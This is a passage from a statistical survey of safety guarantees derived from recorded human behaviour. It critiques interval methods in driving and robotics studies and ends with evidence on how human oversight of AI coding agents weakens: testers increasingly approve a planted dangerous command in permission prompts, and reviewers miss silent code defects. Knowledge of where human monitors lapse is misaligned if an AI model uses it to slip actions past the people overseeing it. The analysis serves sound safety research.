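If the team never gives up, it will eventually make a false report. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the typical error in an observed rate after n trials shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but over an endless series of trials the error will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n. Ordinary confidence intervals also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some transition probability and any sufficiently small δ, every interval of this kind that contains the observed rate will at some point exclude the true value. Their result covers the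 Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Kueffner and colleagues list six papers on MDPs whose correctness proofs fail for this reason, including the one by Suilen and colleagues on changing environments. Of the earlier methods that repeat the loop, they consider only the one by Ashok and colleagues sound. The practical effect is less clear. They could not find a case in which the existing programs with Hoeffding's inequality reliably gave wrong answers, because the inequality is so conservative that the mistake does not show. The risk is greater for an analyst who follows the usual advice and switches to the tighter Clopper–Pearson interval, since earlier work has shown that using that interval to decide when to stop sampling can push its coverage below the stated level.

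### Confidence sequences

The simplest fix is to divide δ among all the looks at the data, but the method of division affects how narrow the interval can get. Suppose a team recalculates Hoeffding's interval after every 100 alarms. If it halves the share of δ at each look, the half-width never falls below 5.9 percentage points, because the increasingly strict confidence requirement eventually offsets the benefit of more data. If the share is instead inversely proportional to the square of the number of looks so far, the half-width after 10,000 alarms is 2.6 points. A single look at the same 10,000 alarms would give 1.4 points.

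Dividing δ across looks treats each look as a new experiment, although nearly all the data are the same as last time. A confidence sequence uses this overlap to give an interval after each observation, such that with probability at least 1 − δ all the intervals contain the true value. The team can therefore look at the data as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who doubts that the miss rate is q and starts with £1:

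1. Before each alarm, the gambler names a probability g of a miss, using only the earlier alarms.
2. If the supervisor misses the alarm, the gambler's money is multiplied by g/q. If the supervisor answers it, the money is multiplied by (1 − g)/(1 − q).
3. The analyst rules out q as soon as the gambler has £(1/δ), which is £20 for δ = 0.05.

The money is a likelihood ratio, because it compares how well the gambler and the value q predicted the data. If q is the true miss rate, the average multiplier is

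q × g/q + (1 − q) × (1 − g)/(1 − q) = g + (1 − g) = 1

The gambler therefore expects to break even for any choice of g, so the gambler's wealth is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is therefore never ruled out during the study. Values far from the truth predict the data badly, so the gambler soon makes a large profit betting against them. Wald's test uses a similar ratio, but with an alternative fixed in advance rather than learned from the data.

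For n alarms without a miss, a gambler who starts with no opinion about the miss rate gives the upper limit

1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n)

After 160 alarms without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 4.9%, compared with 1.9% from a Clopper–Pearson bound computed once. In small samples, the freedom to stop at any time raises the limit substantially. A gambler who expects misses to be rare, with an opinion equivalent to having seen one miss in 100 alarms, gets a limit of 2.4%. This resembles the use of a prior in a credible interval, but the guarantee holds for every true miss rate, and a bad opinion only makes the interval wider.

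Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods in 320 combinations of model and method. Their best method extends the gambler's test to all next states at once, so it need not divide δ among them. They also drop the separate rounds. Each state and action gets its own share of δ and confidence sequence, and the program uses the latest bounds to decide which action to try next. The scores below are the number of samples relative to the best method on each model, averaged over the models.

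| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence for all next states at once | 1.3 |
| Clopper–Pearson with halving shares of δ, continuous updating | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson with shares shrinking by the square, separate rounds | 5.9 |
| Clopper–Pearson with halving shares of δ, separate rounds | 19 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method, corrected | 50 |

The average 50-fold saving that Kueffner and colleagues report comes from the last row, which compares the corrected method with whichever method was best on each model. The saving over the winning confidence sequence alone is about 38-fold. Their correction also added the improvements of Meggendorfer and colleagues, so the gain is not exaggerated by a weak baseline.

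Much of the saving seems to come from steering the data collection. The two methods with halving shares of δ both use Clopper–Pearson intervals, but the one that updates continuously needed only about a twelfth as many samples. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that the up-to-date bounds help the program concentrate on the parts of the model that matter.

### Recorded data as a fixed batch

Steering requires online sampling, in which the analyst can start new runs and choose the actions. Recorded human data are usually a fixed batch. An analyst with a log of last year's alarms, for example, cannot collect more cases of distracted supervisors. Steering therefore does not help with a fixed batch, but the improvements of Meggendorfer and colleagues still apply because they extract more from the same data.

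A batch also limits how precise a guarantee can be. An online algorithm can keep sampling until the interval is as narrow as the user requested. An interval computed from a batch is valid at the stated confidence but may be too wide to use. If the old system never slowed the machine down, the log does not show how supervisors respond to a slowdown, so the analyst must allow for any response, and more logs from the same system would not help. Kueffner and colleagues note that a batch method can reach any desired precision only if further batches are available and the policy that produces them keeps trying every action.

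For a single analysis of a batch, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval is a better choice than a confidence sequence, which is wider because it allows for repeated analyses. For the 6 misses in 200 alarms, the interval's two-sided upper limit is 6.4%, while the confidence sequence of a gambler with no initial opinion gives 9.5%. But the Clopper–Pearson interval requires the batch to be fixed for reasons unrelated to its contents. If a company finds the bound too high, collects another three months of logs and recalculates, this is optional stopping. The same is true if it commissions the analysis because the past few months have been unusually quiet. A confidence sequence that starts at the first recorded alarm remains valid in both situations.

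Researchers who run their own studies can often reduce the amount of data they need by collecting it in two planned steps. Budde and colleagues describe a sound version, in which the analyst spends part of δ on a pilot study and uses the result to set the size of the main study. Suppose the pilot has 44 alarms and the supervisor misses none. With 99% confidence, the miss rate is then below 10%. That leaves an error probability of 0.04 for the main study, which needs about 3,900 alarms to estimate the miss rate to within one percentage point, compared with 9,701 if the rate could be 50%.

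## Safety models built from recorded human behaviour

Most benchmarks for the methods described so far simulate machines, networks or games. A smaller group of studies builds models from recordings of people, mostly drivers, and some of these studies check safety properties. None of the studies below gives a failure probability with a valid confidence level, though two account for sampling error in part of the calculation.

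### Attentive and distracted drivers

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) compared how people steer when they are attentive and when they are using a phone. Several people drove four courses in a car simulator, producing over an hour of training data. An app prompted them to answer a call or a text while driving, and a motion sensor tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. The researchers then built the model in four steps:

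1. A clustering algorithm sorted the recordings into 50 kinds of road situation and divided each of these into three kinds of posture, giving 150 clusters.
2. For each cluster, the researchers collected the steering over the next 1.2 seconds and calculated where it would take a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour.
3. They counted how many of these trajectories stayed in the right lane, moved to the left lane or left the road. The proportions became the transition probabilities.
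4. They linked clusters into a road with a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight. The model has 16 locations, of which seven are off the road and two are at the finish. Each of the other seven has an attentive and a distracted version.

A model checker then computed the highest and lowest probability of leaving the road for a driver who stays attentive and for one who stays distracted. It did the same for finishing without swerving, without braking, and without leaving the right lane.

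Sadigh and colleagues chart results for three subjects but don't give exact figures. All three were more likely to leave the road when there was an obstacle on it. Distraction also made this more likely, by an amount that varied between drivers. One subject often ended up in the left lane, and another rarely braked.

This is little data for a model of this size. An hour contains 3,000 non-overlapping windows of 1.2 seconds, an average of 20 per cluster, and some clusters must have had fewer. Each driver had a separate model, so the average is lower if the hour was the total for all drivers.

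### What "95%" means in the driving model

Sadigh and colleagues recognised that proportions from so little data are uncertain, and put a set of possible values around each one. For an observed proportion p and a confidence level CL, their interval is

[CL × p, (2 − CL) × p]

This formula does not include the number of observations, so one trajectory in five gives the same interval as 1,000 in 5,000. The interval also narrows as the stated confidence rises, and at 100% it shrinks to the single point p. A confidence interval should instead widen, because it has to cover more values to contain the true one more often.

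The table compares the printed formula with the Clopper–Pearson interval for a hypothetical cluster in which 4 of the 20 trajectories move to the left lane. The third column shows how often the printed interval would contain the true value if that value were 20% and researchers repeatedly collected 20 independent trajectories.

| Stated confidence | Printed interval | Actual coverage | Clopper–Pearson interval |
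|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12–28% | 71% | 11.7–31.3% |
| 95% | 19–21% | 22% | 5.7–43.7% |
| 99% | 19.8–20.2% | 22% | 3.6–50.7% |

The printed 95% interval would be about right for a cluster with 6,100 trajectories.

They also use a likelihood-based set, citing Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 article *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui explain how to choose the cut-off β, the lowest log-likelihood that the set accepts. The designer uses resampling or a large-sample approximation to set β for the desired confidence level. Higher confidence requires a lower β and a larger set.

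Sadigh and colleagues print the relationship as

CL = 1 − F(2(β_max − β))

where β_max is the highest possible log-likelihood and F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. In large samples, F is itself the approximate coverage of the set. With CL at 95%, F is 5%, so the "95%" set has a nominal coverage of only 5%. The formula seems to have swapped the confidence level with the allowed chance of error. It also has one degree of freedom too many, because three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two free values. Allowing for this, the coverage is about 16%, and a correct 95% set would be roughly four times as wide.

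This calculation assumes that the log-likelihood uses counts. If the program used proportions instead, as in Nilim and El Ghaoui's notation, the size of the set would not depend on the amount of data, and its coverage would be about 83% with ten trajectories and 97% with 20, by the same approximation. The printed formulas therefore do not show how wide the sets in the published charts should have been, but in both versions the set shrinks as CL rises.

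In the results, the highest probability of leaving the road also fell as Sadigh and colleagues raised CL from 60% to 99%. They suggest that a developer could use this curve to judge when the data are sufficient, but the curve can't show that, because it ignores the sample size and gives a lower risk for a higher stated confidence. Their "95%" is best read as a setting for how far to trust the observed proportions, with 100% meaning complete trust.

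The choice of interval affects the final figure. Suppose that in each of the seven on-road locations, 1 of 20 trajectories leaves the road, and that a run takes four steps. The plain estimate of the probability of leaving the road is 18.5%. The worst case is 19.4% with the printed 95% intervals, but 76% with one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds that split a 5% error probability among the seven locations.

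Unseen events add to the problem, because if no trajectory in a cluster left the road, the printed interval runs from zero to zero. A likelihood set could allow for an unseen departure, but the verification method does not. Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) developed the method in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, and they assume that a transition with zero probability in one member of the set has zero probability in all of them. Yet 20 trajectories that stayed on the road, like the supervisor's 20 clean alarms, only rule out probabilities above 13.9%.

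The comparison between attentive and distracted driving is more credible than the probabilities, because distracted driving was worse at every setting of CL. But with about 20 trajectories per cluster, chance could account for some of the difference for any one driver.

### Predicting other drivers

An automated car also has to predict what other drivers will do. In *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bethge, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2023) used recorded trajectories from a junction without traffic lights to fit separate models for cars turning left, turning right and going straight on. Each model is a Gaussian process, which gives a standard deviation with every prediction. The automated car's safety distance includes a margin that grows with this standard deviation.

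Bethge and colleagues set the margin using Chebyshev's inequality, according to which at most a fraction ω of outcomes lie more than √(1/ω) standard deviations from the mean. For 99% confidence, the margin is ten standard deviations, compared with about 2.6 for a normal distribution. The inequality holds for any distribution whose mean and variance are known exactly, but here both are estimates. They hope the wide margin makes up for errors in the estimates, and acknowledge that a guarantee is still an open problem.

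The researchers checked the margins on 114 right-turning trajectories. A trajectory passed if at least 99% of the predictions along it stayed within the margins. All 114 passed when the model predicted up to 40 steps (1.6 seconds) ahead, and two failed at 41 steps. They then chose 40 steps for the controller and described the bounds as exact at that length.

That conclusion is too strong. Even with a length fixed beforehand and tested on new drivers, 114 passes without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of trajectories fail. Two failures would raise that limit to 5.4%. The true failure rate is unlikely to change sharply between 40 and 41 steps, so choosing the longest length with no failures makes the result look better than it is. The training data also came from the same set of trajectories.

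The controller can also misjudge the other driver's intention. It stops planning for a manoeuvre once the manoeuvre's estimated probability falls below 15%. The safety theorem subtracts the probability of every discarded manoeuvre from the guarantee, so discarding one at just under 15% reduces a 99% guarantee to about 84%. In the single simulated crossing that Bethge and colleagues report, the automated car slowed down, let the other car turn and kept its distance.

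*Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, by Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), considers a lane change. Their method learns an upper limit on how hard the driver behind will accelerate in each situation, instead of estimating the probability of each reaction. It then checks whether the automated car is safe against every driver who stays within that limit. The recordings come from a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving, but the paper does not state how many observations they used.

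This method has an explicit allowance for sampling error. Suppose that the limit depends on p features and that all N independent observations respect it. The chance that more than a fraction ε of new observations would break it is then at most

Σ (from j = 0 to p + 2) C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ

The term for j = 0 is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that none of N observations breaks a given limit. The other terms are needed because the researchers fitted the limit to the same data. With ten features, they would need about 1,900 observations to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of new observations break the limit. If they had fixed the limit in advance, 299 would be enough.

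A search program then looks for behaviour within the limit that causes a collision or blocks the lane change. The method uses each case it finds to tighten the limit without excluding recorded behaviour. After four rounds, the program found no more failures. When Chen and colleagues removed the collision-avoidance rule from the car's controller, the program found a crash, so the search could detect at least one serious fault.

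The formula alone does not guarantee safety. The search relies on random sampling and may miss a failure. The counterexamples used in each round also depend on limits fitted to the same recordings, whereas the theorem assumes the counterexamples are fixed. Using fresh recordings for the final fit would solve this, and Chen and colleagues recommend splitting the data for a similar reason elsewhere in their method. In addition, ε applies only to a single observation. If a lane change contained 50 observations, each with a 1% chance of breaking the limit, the chance of breaking it at least once could be as high as 50%. The paper gives no failure probability for the whole manoeuvre.

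### Walking near a robot

Junges and colleagues, whose robot policies reached the far side of a grid without a crash up to 99% of the time, did not estimate the pedestrian's behaviour by counting transitions. They started from tables of scores for turning left, going straight and turning right, which depend on the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, piece of litter or waypoint. A weighted sum combines the scores for avoiding obstacles, collecting litter and following the path. A formula called softmax then converts the total score qᵢ of each movement into a probability proportional to

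exp(qᵢ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the pedestrian's choices vary. If two movements' scores differ by 0.1, the pedestrian picks the better one 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.05, but only 55% of the time at 0.5. The crash probability therefore depends on τ, which the researchers varied, as well as on the data behind the scores.

The paper does not report how many people or walks the scores represent. The scores and weights come from earlier work by Rothkopf and Ballard, who tested their method on walks by simulated figures with known goals. It is therefore unclear how much of the final model is based on recordings of people.

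The model does include one kind of uncertainty, because the tables do not specify which obstacle the pedestrian responds to when two are equally close. Junges, Jansen and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that such ties are rare in reality but common on a grid. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities across all ways of resolving them. The gap between these probabilities shows how much the missing rule matters, but it would not shrink if the same tables came from ten times as many walks. The 99% figure leaves out even this uncertainty, because the researchers resolved every tie with a fixed rule for that analysis.

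Model checking was more useful for finding faults in the pedestrian model. On a 20×20 grid, most simulated pedestrians needed more than 30 steps to cross, because the model rewards reaching waypoints but does not penalise walking in circles. Many also left the grid, because the scores do not account for its edges. Junges and colleagues conclude that the model probably contradicts some of the observed behaviour, a problem that a confidence interval around each probability would not have revealed.

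### Choices in online experiments

Online studies can recruit many more people, but the behaviour they record is further from real driving or physical work. For *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) recruited 206 licensed drivers. Each driver read two scenarios of three scenes, illustrated with computer-generated images, and chose what to do in each scene. In the highway scenario, another car suddenly cut in, and in the suburban one, the automated car slowed down for no visible reason before a school came into view.

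The researchers sorted the answers into three states: normal, alert and takeover. They calculated the proportion of people who moved from each state to each of the others between scenes. For instance, 25 of the 57 people who were alert in the first highway scene took over in the second, a transition probability of 43.9%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 31% to 58%, but the paper reports only the point estimate.

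Some of the other estimates rest on very few people. In the first suburban scene, only about four participants were in the takeover state. Three of them stayed there, a probability of 75% (interval 19% to 99%). None returned to normal, but the 95% upper bound on the probability of returning is 53%. Tanevska and colleagues conclude that people who take over stay in control 75–100% of the time in both environments, but their table shows 50% for the last suburban transition, where about 24 people were in the takeover state.

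They also tested the model's assumptions. Transition probabilities changed significantly between scenes in both environments, and on the highway, people's earlier states helped predict their next one. A single Markov chain for the whole highway scenario would therefore be wrong.

The study did not check a safety property, which the researchers plan to do later with PRISM, but their tables contain enough data to check a simple one. About 130 of the 206 people did not take over when the other car cut in. If safety required a takeover, the failure probability would be 63%, with a 95% upper bound of 69%. This bound needs no Markov assumption, but it is based on what people said they would do after reading a story, which may differ from what they do in a moving car.

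In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) collected far more decisions per person. In one experiment, 200 online workers each played 15 games in which they moved to a goal on a 6×6 grid. The researchers trained a neural network on about 70,000 decisions from 160 of them. That figure is puzzling, because 160 people playing 15 games of at most 20 moves could make only 48,000 moves. On 20 other people, the network predicted the next move correctly 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that assumed people always take the shortest path.

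In a larger experiment, 190 people each played 30 games on an 8×8 grid with an AI partner. The network's accuracy on new people was 79%. In a later experiment, players were no longer told which goal to reach, and accuracy fell to 61% when the network assumed a random goal and to 73% when it inferred the goal from the partner's moves.

Accuracy of this kind is a poor measure of safety. A model that always predicted that the supervisor would answer the alarm would have been right for 194 of the 200 alarms, or 97%, but its predicted probability of a miss would have been zero. The closest figure to a failure probability in Yu and colleagues' work is the share of games in the larger experiment in which the two players collided, about 15.8%. They report no interval for this figure.

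### Data set sizes and the treatment of sampling error

| Study | People | Observations | Safety result | Sampling error in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Results for 3 | Over an hour of driving | Range for the probability of leaving the road | Attempted, but the stated confidence is wrong |
| Junges and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Probability of crossing without a crash | None |
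| Bethge and colleagues | Not stated | 114 right turns, plus other manoeuvres | Safe distance in one simulated crossing | In part, treating estimated means and variances as exact |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | No failure found in a lane change | In the limit on acceleration only |
| Tanevska and colleagues | 206 | 1,236 scene responses | None | None |
| Yu and colleagues, 6×6 grid | 160 for training | About 70,000 decisions | None | None |

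The studies have from about a hundred to tens of thousands of observations, but those that report the number of people recorded include at most a few hundred. This limits what they could show about new people, even with valid intervals. If researchers watched 206 randomly chosen people once each and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 1.4%.

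## Whether observations of people meet the statistical assumptions

The argument from observations of people to a safety guarantee has four premises:

1. The model's states include everything about a person that affects what they do next.
2. The observations are independent.
3. The people in the study represent the people who will use the system.
4. People behave the same way once the system is in use.

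If all four assumptions hold, the uncertainty set contains the true model at the stated confidence level, and the bound on harm follows. But the assumptions are claims about people, which no proof can establish. If one is false, the software may still report the same bound at the same 95% confidence level, with no sign of the error.

### Hidden fatigue

Suppose a supervisor is rested on 90% of shifts and misses 1% of alarms on them. On the other 10% of shifts the supervisor is tired and misses 21%. Nobody records fatigue, so the data show only an average miss rate of 3%. Suppose also that harm occurs only if the supervisor misses two alarms in a row. A model without fatigue puts the chance of missing any given pair at 0.03², or 0.09%. The true figure is

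0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.21² = 0.0045

or 0.45%, five times as high. Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. The upper limit of 5.8% from 6 misses in 200 alarms gives a bound of 0.34% for a pair, which is already too low, and more data would bring it closer to 0.09%.

Leaving a state out of the model can also make a bound too high. The model without fatigue gives a 26% chance of at least one miss in ten alarms, but the true chance is about 18%, because the misses cluster on tired shifts. Whether the bound is too high or too low depends on how harm arises.

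Experiments suggest that people's recent history often affects what they do. Yu and colleagues found that players' moves in their grid-world games depended significantly on earlier moves, and that their network predicted better when given the history. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that failed the visible checks, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed them. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

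These are small numbers from 18 people, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap (29% to 71% and 0.2% to 41%). If the effect is real, though, a model of oversight needs to account for how recently the person last saw a failure.

The obvious fix is to add the missing variable to the state, but that requires measuring it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants with smart glasses and a watch. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the defects people caught from those they missed. Some gaze measures did in the pooled data, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Gaze may therefore be a poor stand-in for attention in a model. Participants' confidence was no better a guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Time spent was the clearest sign. Participants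 averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so it is not purely a sign of attention.

A system that observes only indirect signs can still estimate the hidden state. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) does this with an interval hidden Markov model. The transition probabilities are intervals, as in an interval MDP, but the monitor receives only signs, each of which a hidden state produces with some probability. After each sign, the monitor computes the highest risk of harm across all models that fit the intervals.

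For example, suppose that a tired supervisor responds slowly to 60% of alarms and a rested one to 10%, and that between 5% and 20% of shifts are tired ones. After one slow response, the probability that the supervisor is tired is at most

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The worst-case chance of missing the next alarm rises from 5% to 13%, and the system could respond by slowing the machine down.

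Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated aircraft, robots and a board game. In a typical robot benchmark, the interval monitor almost never underestimated the risk, while a monitor that used single estimates instead of intervals underestimated it for almost half of the observed sequences. The intervals converge to the true probabilities only if the model has the true set of states. When the researchers withheld some of the variables, this guarantee no longer held, and in the board game the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk substantially.

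The method also learns from recordings in which the states are visible, even though the monitor can't detect them later. To apply it to fatigue, researchers would need a study that measures fatigue directly. The method offers no protection against a state that nobody thought of.

Counting harm over whole shifts, as in statistical model checking, does cover such states within a shift.

### Many observations of a few people

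Human data usually come in clusters, with many observations of each person. Suppose that 5% of supervisors miss 20% of alarms and the rest never miss one, so the average miss rate is 1%. A study of ten supervisors has a 60% chance of including none of those who miss alarms. If each answers 100 alarms, the study then has 1,000 alarms without a miss, and the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.3%. In this example, the bound is therefore below the true average miss rate at least 60% of the time, despite its stated confidence of 95%.

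Statisticians describe clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two observations of the same person. It is 0 if everyone has the same miss rate, and 1 if each person either misses every alarm or none. Suppose a study has n observations in total, with m from each person. Each observation is correlated with m − 1 others, so the variance of the overall rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent observations. The data are therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent observations, called the effective sample size:

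n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.19, so the 1,000 alarms provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. With no failures in 50 independent alarms, the bound is 5.8%, which is above the true average of 1%.

The same correction applies to the 70,000 decisions in Yu and colleagues' smaller grid world, which came from 160 people making about 437 decisions each. With ρ = 0.1, these decisions carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. Yu and colleagues do not report ρ, so 0.1 is an assumption. It is not an extreme one, since a group in which half of the people miss 2% of alarms and half miss 20% has a ρ of about 0.08. If ρ were only 0.01, the data would be equivalent to about 13,000 independent decisions.

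As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by ρ, here 160/ρ = 1,600. Recording the same 160 people for another year would therefore add almost nothing to it, while recruiting another 160 would double it.

Clustering affects conclusions in real studies too. Dissanayake and colleagues compared the 50% and 9% detection rates using two tests. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect) was 0.023 when the test treated every task as independent and 0.046 when it kept each participant's tasks together. They relied on the second figure because several tasks came from the same people.

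If the guarantee covers one named supervisor, differences between people are irrelevant, but that person's observations can still cluster by shift. For the supervisor with hidden fatigue, ρ within a shift is about 0.12. With ten alarms per shift, 200 alarms then give about as much information as 95 independent ones.

The formula is a useful warning but a weak basis for a guarantee, because it corrects the variance without guaranteeing coverage. It also requires a value for ρ, which is hard to estimate from a few people and impossible to estimate from a record with no misses. Taking one observation from each randomly chosen person removes the need for the formula, but gives only an average over people. To find out how bad the worst users might be, the analyst has to treat each person as a unit.

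### The scenario approach

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for systems whose parameters vary at random, such as a drone that flies in different weather each day. The method can be applied to human data by treating each person's parameter values, like each day's weather, as a draw from a distribution that the analyst doesn't need to know. The analyst samples N people, computes the failure probability for each, and records the highest.

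How many future users could be worse than that? The formula for a clean record of N alarms gives the answer, because a sample that contains nobody from the worst part of the population is like a record with no misses. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of the population worse than the worst of the N people is at most

1 − δ^(1/N)

| People sampled | Largest share of users who could be worse than the worst person sampled (95% confidence) |
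|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A study like the driving experiment that reported results for three drivers could therefore provide very little information about other drivers, however long it recorded each of them. However, the required number of people does not depend on how many states or parameters the model has. Badings and colleagues applied the method to a drone model with 900 random parameters.

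An analyst may instead want to know what share of users exceed a limit fixed in advance, such as missing 5% of alarms. If 20 of 100 people exceed it, Badings and colleagues' theorem for this case gives an upper bound of 34.6% of the population at 90% confidence. This bound is looser than necessary. Because the limit is fixed, each person either passes or fails, so an ordinary one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is valid and gives about 26% at the same confidence.

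#### When each person's failure probability is uncertain

The scenario approach in this form requires the exact failure probability for every sampled person, but a real study has only a limited record of each person. In their 2024 work on uncertain environments, Schnitzer and colleagues account for this additional uncertainty by computing an interval MDP for every sampled environment and using its worst-case value in place of the exact one.

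With 300 intervals at 99.99% confidence each, there is a 3% chance that at least one is wrong. That is too high for an overall confidence of 99%, so their theorem allows for a few wrong intervals and raises the bound slightly to compensate. On five of their six simulated benchmarks, they checked the policy in 300 environments, with up to a million runs in each. They guaranteed that at most 2.7% of new environments would exceed the reported limit. Had they known the failure probabilities exactly, the figure would have been 1.5%. In tests, only 0.2% to 0.5% of environments exceeded the limit, so the bound held but was loose.

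A simulator can easily produce a million runs per environment, but nobody can collect that many observations from each person. Suppose 300 supervisors each answer 40 alarms without a miss. At 99.99% confidence, the upper limit on each supervisor's miss rate is 21%. Even with 12,000 alarms and no misses, the theorem guarantees only, with 99% confidence, that at most 2.7% of supervisors miss more than 21% of alarms. Lowering the limit to 1% would require each supervisor to answer 917 alarms without a miss, or about 275,000 alarms in total.

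The theorem also lets the analyst ignore the worst few people, which can tighten the limit if those people are unusual. Ignoring the ten worst of 300 raises the share of users the guarantee doesn't cover from 2.7% to 7.5%. This trade-off is questionable in a safety case because the worst few people may cause most of the harm.

The guarantees also differ in what they assume about the system's policy. Badings and colleagues allow a different policy for every sampled set of parameters. Their result means that a good policy exists for most people, but the system has to know each person's parameters to use it. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives guarantees for the policy that the system will use. Schnitzer and colleagues do the same without knowing the parameters. They also train the policy on one set of environments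 and check it on another, so that it can't just fit the people used to test it.

### Who takes part

All the figures in the table rest on the assumption that researchers draw the sample at random from the future users. Real samples rarely meet this condition. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were 19 to 35 years old and had to be able to work without prescription glasses because the study used smart glasses. Yu and colleagues recruited workers from an online marketplace.

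A larger sample of the same kind does not help. If the study cannot reach a share s of the future users, the share who could be worse than the worst participant is at most

s + (1 − s)ε

where ε is the share from the table. With 300 participants and 5% of users out of reach, the limit is 5.9% instead of 1%. Even an unlimited sample would leave it at 5%.

A guarantee based on simulated people may not hold for real people if their characteristics are distributed differently. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) lets the analyst draw parameters from any distribution, such as a uniform or a Beta distribution. A guarantee that covers 99% of the values drawn from a uniform distribution need not cover 99% of people. For example, an analyst might draw supervisors' miss rates uniformly from 0 to 20% and get a guarantee that covers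 only rates up to 19.8%. If a tenth of real supervisors have miss rates above 19.8%, the guarantee does not cover that tenth.

The best repair is to sample at random from a list of actual users and follow up those who decline, but a new product has no such list. Another option is to assume nothing about the distribution. For a drone of unknown mass, Badings and colleagues argue that a probability distribution is unrealistic when there is no information about how likely each value is. They require the controller to work for every mass in a given range. The equivalent for people would be a guarantee that covers every supervisor who misses at most 10% of alarms, and a test that supervisors must pass before they start. The company would then have to show that its test works, which is easier than showing that its volunteers are typical.

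### How people adapt to the system

Even a perfect random sample describes people only as they were during the study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes stable behaviour, and that long exposure to AI may change how people respond.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence of such change from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

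The study has one observation per person, so clustering within people is not a problem. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the overall rate is narrow, at about 12% to 16%, but it does not contain the rate for long sessions. An analyst who used only early requests would estimate an 83% probability that a person approves a dangerous command, but this probability later rises to about 95%.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and testers with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. They also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. But the direction of the result fits its usage data, in which users approve 97% of permission requests.

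People change how they oversee a system, as well as how carefully. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's data that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A model based on new users' approvals would therefore be wrong about experienced users in at least two ways, with opposite effects on safety. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes shortcuts that experienced developers adopt, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, which lets defects go unnoticed when the tests don't catch them.

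Oversight can also improve. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, which may have made them more careful, but they may also have improved with practice.

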